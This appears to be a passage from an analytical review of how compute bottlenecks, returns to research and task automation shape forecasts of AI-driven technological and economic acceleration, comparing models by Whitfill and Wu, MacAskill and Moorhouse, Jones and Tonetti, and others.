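Now suppose the largest training runs also grow tenfold. An experiment at that scale needs ten times as much computation at half the price, so it costs five times as much as before. The laboratory has five times as much computation per employee, so it can run half as many of these experiments per employee as before. Use falls only by half when the price rises fivefold, which gives a σ of about 0.43.

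Random errors in the data are probably too small to explain the gap between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The 95 per cent range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and reaches only about 0.7 for the second. The result depends mainly on whether researchers need computation in general or experiments close to the largest scale.

Some evidence supports the second version, because taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate more than it should have if only total computation mattered. But the second version also relies more heavily on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Because they applied this ratio to every company and year, the number of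 large experiments never changes in the data, even though it is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure.

The other data are uncertain too, because the staff counts include people who don't do research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar. However, 0.89 is below the threshold of one, though its margin of error includes one.

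Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. It is still unclear whether experiments need that increase.

### What counting compute does to r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculate the effect on r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using the Cobb-Douglas case and data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The growth rates are in log points, which add up over time. A rate of 1.1 a year means a quantity triples every year.

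| Quantity | Growth per year | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing power | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| Number of staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Efficiency of training | 1.1 | 3-fold |

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input, the middle of a range from 59 to about 75 per cent. The lower figure comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. The higher figure counts only research staff, but includes their company stock and a broader set of research costs.

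If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Including computing power raises the growth rate of research input to about 1.15 a year and lowers r to 0.96, which applies when staff and computing power grow together. If AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays fixed, only the third of research input that comes from thinking can grow, so the value to compare with the threshold is 0.96/3, or about 0.32.

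Ho and Whitfill's other estimates of r measure effort by the number of published papers, which already reflects both staff and computing power, so they need only the second correction. Their central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI become roughly 0.4 to 0.6, all below one. Before this correction, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. The threshold would be 2.4 if computing power's share were 59 per cent, and 4 if it were 75 per cent.

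This calculation assumes that a laboratory's spending shows how much each input contributes, which is true only if it can buy as much of each as it wants at market prices. If a company can't find as many top researchers as it wants to hire, its spending on staff understates their contribution, so the calculation overstates the importance of computing power. The threefold cut also depends on σ being one. The long-run condition would go back to r > 1 if thinking and computing power were substitutes, but even an r of 4 would not be enough if they were complements.

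AI researchers also need chips to run. Suppose a laboratory uses two-thirds of its chips for experiments and one-third for AI researchers, which is the best split in the Cobb-Douglas case with the same shares. Doubling the number of AI researchers by taking chips from experiments would reduce effective research effort by about 20 per cent. More efficient AI researchers would avoid this trade-off because the laboratory could run more of them on the same chips.

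### Laboratories in other sciences

Outside AI, the scarce equipment might be microscopes, telescopes or factories for testing new products. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a worked example for research as a whole, again in the Cobb-Douglas case. Labour accounts for about 70 per cent of US research spending, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that thinking makes up 70 per cent of research input and that physical work and equipment make up the rest.

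If λ is 0.75 and thinking is the only input, a tenfold speed-up takes 21.5 times as much thinking. If research also needs physical inputs and these stay fixed, the same speed-up takes about 80 times as much thinking (10^[1/(0.7 × 0.75)]), which is about 3.7 times the first figure.

Keeping up the faster pace also becomes harder. Thinking has to grow by 57 per cent a year, rather than the 40 per cent that would be enough if it were the only input. Over a decade, it would have to increase roughly 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. That is far below the ten-million-fold increase in the paper's conservative scenario, so MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a century of technological progress within a decade.

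The 70 per cent figure is only a rough guide. AI without robots can't do the physical labour in research, such as preparing samples. But AI might take over some work that research budgets now count as equipment or services.

The choice of σ matters more. With a σ of 0.5 and the same shares, more thinking without more physical inputs could raise effective research effort at most 3.3-fold and make progress at most 2.5 times faster.

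### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones models the same problem in more detail, treating research as many tasks that all contribute to a result. Developing a drug, for example, involves finding a target, designing a molecule, and testing it in cells, animals and people. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the others. In the model, progress depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

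The model represents these bottlenecks by the kind of average it takes across tasks. Jones mostly uses the harmonic mean, which gives the slowest tasks much more weight than an ordinary average, where brilliant work on one task could make up for poor work on another. The harmonic mean of two tasks at speed 1 is 1, and if one becomes infinitely fast, the mean rises only to 2. Using the harmonic mean is equivalent to a σ of 0.5 between tasks.

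Suppose machines and other non-labour costs account for a third of research spending, which is close to the US figure. If every task that machines already do became instant and free, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. It would speed up 1.5-fold because those tasks would no longer take time, and another 1.5-fold because the money saved would be spent on the remaining tasks. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, because microscopes and buildings account for the rest, infinitely capable AI would make progress only 1.44 times faster.

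AI makes a much bigger difference when it takes over tasks from people. The table gives the largest possible speed-up when machines are infinitely productive at every task they do.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now. If they take over 60 per cent, they must also be roughly 100 times as productive as today's research machines. If they take over 80 per cent, they need to be only about ten times as productive.

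The larger figures in the table assume that all research machines, including particle accelerators and telescopes, improve without limit. Suppose instead that AI did all the human tasks instantly and at no cost, but existing equipment, which takes a third of the budget, got no better. By the same equations, a laboratory that could spend its whole budget on equipment would progress nine times faster, while one that couldn't obtain any more equipment would progress only three times faster. Much of the benefit of cheap AI researchers could therefore depend on how quickly laboratories can add equipment.

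The harmonic mean has some empirical support. In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Jones studied how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that the harmonic mean fit well in the typical field. But they compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different amounts of equipment, so the result is only indirect evidence about chips and experiments.

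Jones also points to past improvements in research tools. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. We would expect this if other tasks were holding economics back, although economists may also have used computers for calculations of little value.

The bottleneck should be stronger in some fields than in others. AI could enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, but drug development and particle physics involve more experiments. Jones argues that slow fields would hold back the whole economy, because people need the products of many fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall technological progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy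 biology could make up for a complete lack of progress in medicine. Both could be right, since a century's worth of new technology might arrive in a few fields without raising living standards by as much as a century of ordinary growth would.

The bottleneck from human tasks could also shrink over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research with a σ of 0.61 between tasks and assumes that AI never takes over all of them. In this model, progress can still accelerate on fixed chips if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough and AI researchers become efficient enough to overcome rising difficulty. But the model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Automating every human task would not remove the limit on computing power for experiments.

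### Getting more from the same equipment

AI researchers could use their extra thinking to choose better experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if equipment were the main constraint, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. There are early signs that AI can help choose experiments. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were more accurate than human experts, at least in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work.

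Choosing experiments better doesn't necessarily remove the limit, though. If one experiment in ten produces a useful result, choosing only the useful ones would make a laboratory ten times as productive, but better selection couldn't raise productivity any further. To keep offsetting the shortage, AI researchers would have to learn more and more from each experiment.

Simulation could replace some physical experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse name materials science, robotics and parts of biology as candidates. AI researchers could also reanalyse existing data. But simulations need computing power, so a shortage of chips may limit research instead of a shortage of laboratories. Simulations also need to be accurate, and researchers may need physical experiments to check that they are.

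In AI research, the most important alternative is to test ideas on small models. If an experiment with a thousandth of the usual computing power predicted the result at full scale, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this advantage in their second version, but show that a constant advantage gives a one-time boost and doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, the advantage would have to keep growing, with AI researchers learning to predict full-scale results from smaller and smaller tests.

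Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already use very small models to make some predictions, such as how a model's performance will improve with more computing power. Such predictions may be less reliable for a new technique whose benefits appear only in large models.

Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many equally useful experiments. Because both inputs double, effective research effort also doubles, and progress accelerates when r is above one, whatever the value of σ.

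Algorithmic advances can relieve a shortage of computing power only if a laboratory uses the savings to run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that these advances benefit research and training equally, so they don't change how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest training run. A laboratory could instead stop making its largest models more capable for a while and put the savings into experiments, but what it learned might then be less useful for building more capable models later.

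In fields other than AI, laboratories could expand. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong incentives to move people into running experiments under AI direction, and later to use robots. The amount of equipment would then grow along with the amount of thinking, as it did when researchers were human, but no faster than people or robots could build it.

AI companies could test how much a shortage of computing power limits their research. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Varying the number of AI researchers as well would distinguish the effect of scarce computing power from the effect of crowding. If doubling the researchers alone made progress 1.2 times as fast, but doubling their experimental compute too made it 1.7 times as fast, λ would be about 0.77. Using only the first result would give an estimate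 of about 0.26.

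## How much do these differences change forecasts of AI-driven growth?

The differences could reverse some forecasts and barely affect others. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but they would conclude the opposite if r, the returns to research, were about 1.8 instead of 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of centuries of progress within a decade still holds under large changes in λ and β, the parallelisation and difficulty exponents. In other models, growth depends more on how quickly machines take over the last tasks that people do.

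### Is AI progress already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments combine into a single input, research effort, and that all of it faces the same diminishing returns. This lets them use data from a time when people did almost all the research to predict what happens when AI does more of it, but the prediction changes if λ or β is different for AI.

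They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. With a fixed stock of chips, acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

where e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and c is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises about 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Cunningham and colleagues estimate c at 6.5 from past models. With r at 1, e has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

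The threshold is easier to interpret in doublings of A. Each doubling adds about 4.5 points, and 4.5 successive gains of 15 per cent roughly double research effort. So when r is 1, each doubling of A has to double research effort to meet the threshold. The same condition applies in the simplest model of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling A would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold.

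The next table shows how the threshold changes with r. Cunningham and colleagues report the threshold for an r of 1, and the others are calculated here from their formula. The percentages are in log points.

| r | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Gain needed each time A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (US economy) | 48% | 8.7 times |
| 0.5 | 31% | 4 times |
| 0.83 (chess software) | 19% | 2.3 times |
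| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 1.7 | 9% | 1.5 times |
| 1.9 (highest estimate for three AI subfields) | 8% | 1.4 times |

Acceleration sustains itself only if r is at least about 1.8, although the threshold and the estimated gain both round to 9 per cent at an r of 1.7. If the constant ability of AI copies raised r by 40 to 90 per cent, as the correction for falling human ability does in US data, the threshold would be between 11 and 8 per cent. If AI researchers instead crowded each other more than people do, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.4 with β unchanged, r would fall to 0.53 and the threshold would rise to 29 per cent.

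### How firm are the 15 and 9 per cent figures?

Even for human research, an r of 1 is a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues get it by assuming that algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments all triple each year. Other estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on model size and on which improvements count. If efficiency grows tenfold while staff and computing power still triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold is 7 per cent, below the estimated gain. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, r is 0.83 and the threshold is 18 per cent.

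Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, because AI now does more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, r would be 0.68. But the estimate that efficiency triples each year dates from 2024, and efficiency may have grown faster since then.

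The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort also rises less than staff productivity if experiments need computing power. If staff account for a third of research input, as in the estimate for OpenAI in the previous section, making them four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold. At that rate, the gain is 3 per cent per point, and r would have to be above 5 for acceleration to sustain itself.

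However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose the first eight points together made research only 10 per cent more productive and the next eight provided the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent gain would then be 16 per cent per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so their estimate for the past two years doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

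c could fall below 6.5 if the supply of chips stopped growing. That value comes from the relationship between models' scores and the computing power used to train them, and it assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only up to the level that the available computing power can support. A laboratory with 100 units of computing power for training would then benefit from raising A from 50 to 100, but not from 100 to 200. If c were half as large, the threshold at an r of 1 would double to 31 per cent.

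Faster AI progress might also do little for economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad capabilities that raise output across the economy. AI could improve ever faster at tasks that computers can check automatically but gain little ability in work with less clear goals. A forecast based on the exponents in the idea production function would then be right about the pace of AI research but overstate its effect on growth.

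### Centuries of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts technological progress as a whole, not just in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, which makes r about 0.31. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort matches human effort and then grows fivefold a year for a decade. They calculate that total factor productivity would rise about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the current rate. Solving their equation in continuous time gives a rise of about 33-fold, or 280 years of progress at the current rate.

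This forecast doesn't need an r above one, because it doesn't rely on progress in the wider economy to increase research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead base the growth of effort on trends in computing. In their conservative scenario, additional chips for running AI double effort each year, and more efficient algorithms multiply it by another 2.5. Effort growing that fast produces a lot of progress even if returns diminish steeply.

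The next table applies the continuous-time version of their equation to different assumptions. Each row makes one change to the conservative scenario and keeps initial productivity growth at 1.25 per cent a year.

| Assumption | Years of normal progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 | 280 |
| λ rises to 1 | 400 |
| β falls to 1.68 | 380 |
| λ falls to 0.4 | 110 |
| Physical inputs stay fixed and thinking is 70% of research input (Cobb-Douglas) | 170 |
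| Algorithms stop improving, so effort only doubles each year | 80 |
| Effort beyond 100 times the initial level has no effect | 70 |
| Speed rises only with the logarithm of effort | 38 |
| Physical inputs stay fixed and are complements to thinking (σ = 0.5) | At most 18 |

The forecast is at least a century of progress in a decade for every constant λ and β in the table. Raising λ or lowering β to correct for the falling ability of human researchers adds 100 years or more of progress. Lowering λ to about what groups of AI agents have achieved in experiments removes 170 years, leaving slightly more than a century.

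The shape of the equation matters much more. A ceiling on useful effort, a logarithmic response to effort, or fixed physical inputs that thinking cannot replace would each bring the total below a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is no longer clear in the logarithmic version. The table's 38-year figure for that version is low partly because it includes the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which their calculation leaves out.

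The row without algorithmic progress shows that the forecast also depends on diminishing returns within AI research. The conservative scenario assumes that algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient over the decade, even without a software feedback loop. If those gains became much harder to find, effort in every other field would grow more slowly too. A strong feedback loop would have the opposite effect. In the paper's aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, and the equation gives about 660 years of progress.

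### A singularity within six years

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues produces the fastest growth of these forecasts. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, the point at which its equations imply infinite growth. In the model, progress in each sector speeds up progress in others and higher output raises research spending, and together these effects outweigh the diminishing returns.

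A simplified calculation shows why so little automation outside software could matter. Suppose AI does all the research on software and 5 per cent of the research on chips, and the Cobb-Douglas equation describes how tasks combine. With the number of human researchers fixed, progress accelerates if

r for software + 0.05 × r for chips > 1

Bloom and colleagues' data give an r of about 5 for chip density. If AI does 5 per cent of chip research, the second term is 0.25, and the threshold for software's r is only 0.75. The estimate for chess software, 0.83, is above that threshold. If AI did 10 per cent of chip research, the threshold would be 0.5. But if r for chips were 1 instead of 5, automating 5 per cent of chip research would lower the threshold only to 0.95.

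These figures leave out the extra research funding that comes from higher output, so they don't reproduce the simulation. They also assume that AI's fast progress on 5 per cent of the tasks is useful even if people do the other 95 per cent no faster. If tasks are strong complements, AI's contribution soon stops growing. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Their forecast therefore depends on the speed of automation as well as on r.

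The simulation is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for today's AI because it starts after AI has taken over all software research. It also includes economic feedback, which they leave out of their calibration because they expect it to be slower. Their estimates imply that the feedback from AI to better algorithms currently has a strength of about 0.56, while acceleration requires a strength of 1. In the fuller version of their model, the strengths of the feedback loops add up, so feedback from revenue spent on more chips and data would have to supply the other 0.44. They have not yet estimated whether it does.

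### Slow acceleration when some tasks resist automation

Growth could also accelerate over decades instead of years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which both production and research consist of many tasks that machines gradually take over from people. Their exponents resemble MacAskill and Moorhouse's. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates, so r is one third.

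The main difference is that Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. If AI became infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work, roughly the share they attribute to cognitive labour, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only 18 per cent. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by 50 per cent, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple.

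They simulate two futures. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in US private business, and growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Newer simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), slides for a May 2026 talk, leave the first future almost unchanged but raise growth in 2040 to 13 per cent in the second.

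Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = r × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

θ_L and θ_K are the percentage gains in what workers and machines, respectively, can do at each task when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent. The share of income that goes to machines and other capital, s, settles at about 36 per cent. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Φ is 0.95 in the first future and 2.06 in the second. The whole difference comes from θ_K, which is 4.1 for private business and 10 for computers.

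Since Φ is proportional to r, raising r by just over 5 per cent would seem enough to make growth explode in the first future. But Jones and Tonetti chose θ_K to match how fast machines have improved in the past. If r had been higher all along, ideas would have accumulated faster, and each one must have improved machines by less. The two changes cancel out, as a second version of the formula shows:

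Φ ≈ (growth of worker productivity at each task + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

This version contains neither λ nor β. The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, about 1.7 per cent in private business. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which essential tasks machines did in each decade. If the true rate were half as high, Φ would fall from about 1 to less than 0.6.

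The returns to research would matter in this model if they differed between AI and people. If AI raised r by 40 per cent, past data would still determine θ_K, and Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.33, enough for growth eventually to explode. The explosion might still take a long time, because even in the computer-industry future, where Φ is about 2, automating nearly all of the weak links takes around 40 years.

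Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that this forecast is far too slow. It responds to a later draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which σ is 0.2. It expects robots to match human workers at general physical labour by about 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's value for σ would then matter much less, because human labour would no longer be a weak link. Their historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But the critique mainly extrapolates from AI's progress at cognitive tasks to physical ones, and shortages of energy or materials could still limit growth after robots replaced people.

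Forecasts for the next few years are closer to Jones and Tonetti's slower future. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, the median respondent in each group expected GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, about half a percentage point above typical medium-run forecasts. In the most modest of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a point to GDP growth by 2030. The model behind these scenarios is about AI automating cognitive work, so modest growth by 2030 would be weak evidence about the returns to AI research.

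### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Exponents assumed | Taken from human research? | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: AI progress is not yet self-sustaining | r = 1 | Yes, from AI research that people mostly did | An r above about 1.8, or a gain in research effort above 15% per index point |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: more than 300 years of progress in a decade | λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | β comes from US data, but λ is an assumption | A λ that shrinks quickly as effort grows, or physical inputs that thinking cannot replace |
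| Davidson and colleagues: a singularity within six years | Diminishing returns in every research sector | Partly, through past trends in AI progress | Weaker feedback between sectors, or slow automation of the remaining tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business: 2.5% growth by 2075 | λ = 1, β = 3 | Yes, from Bloom and colleagues | Much faster automation of the tasks people still do |
| Jones, computer industry: 13% growth by 2040 | λ = 1, β = 3 in the March version of the model | Yes, from Bloom and colleagues | Slower improvement in machines, or essential tasks that machines never take over |
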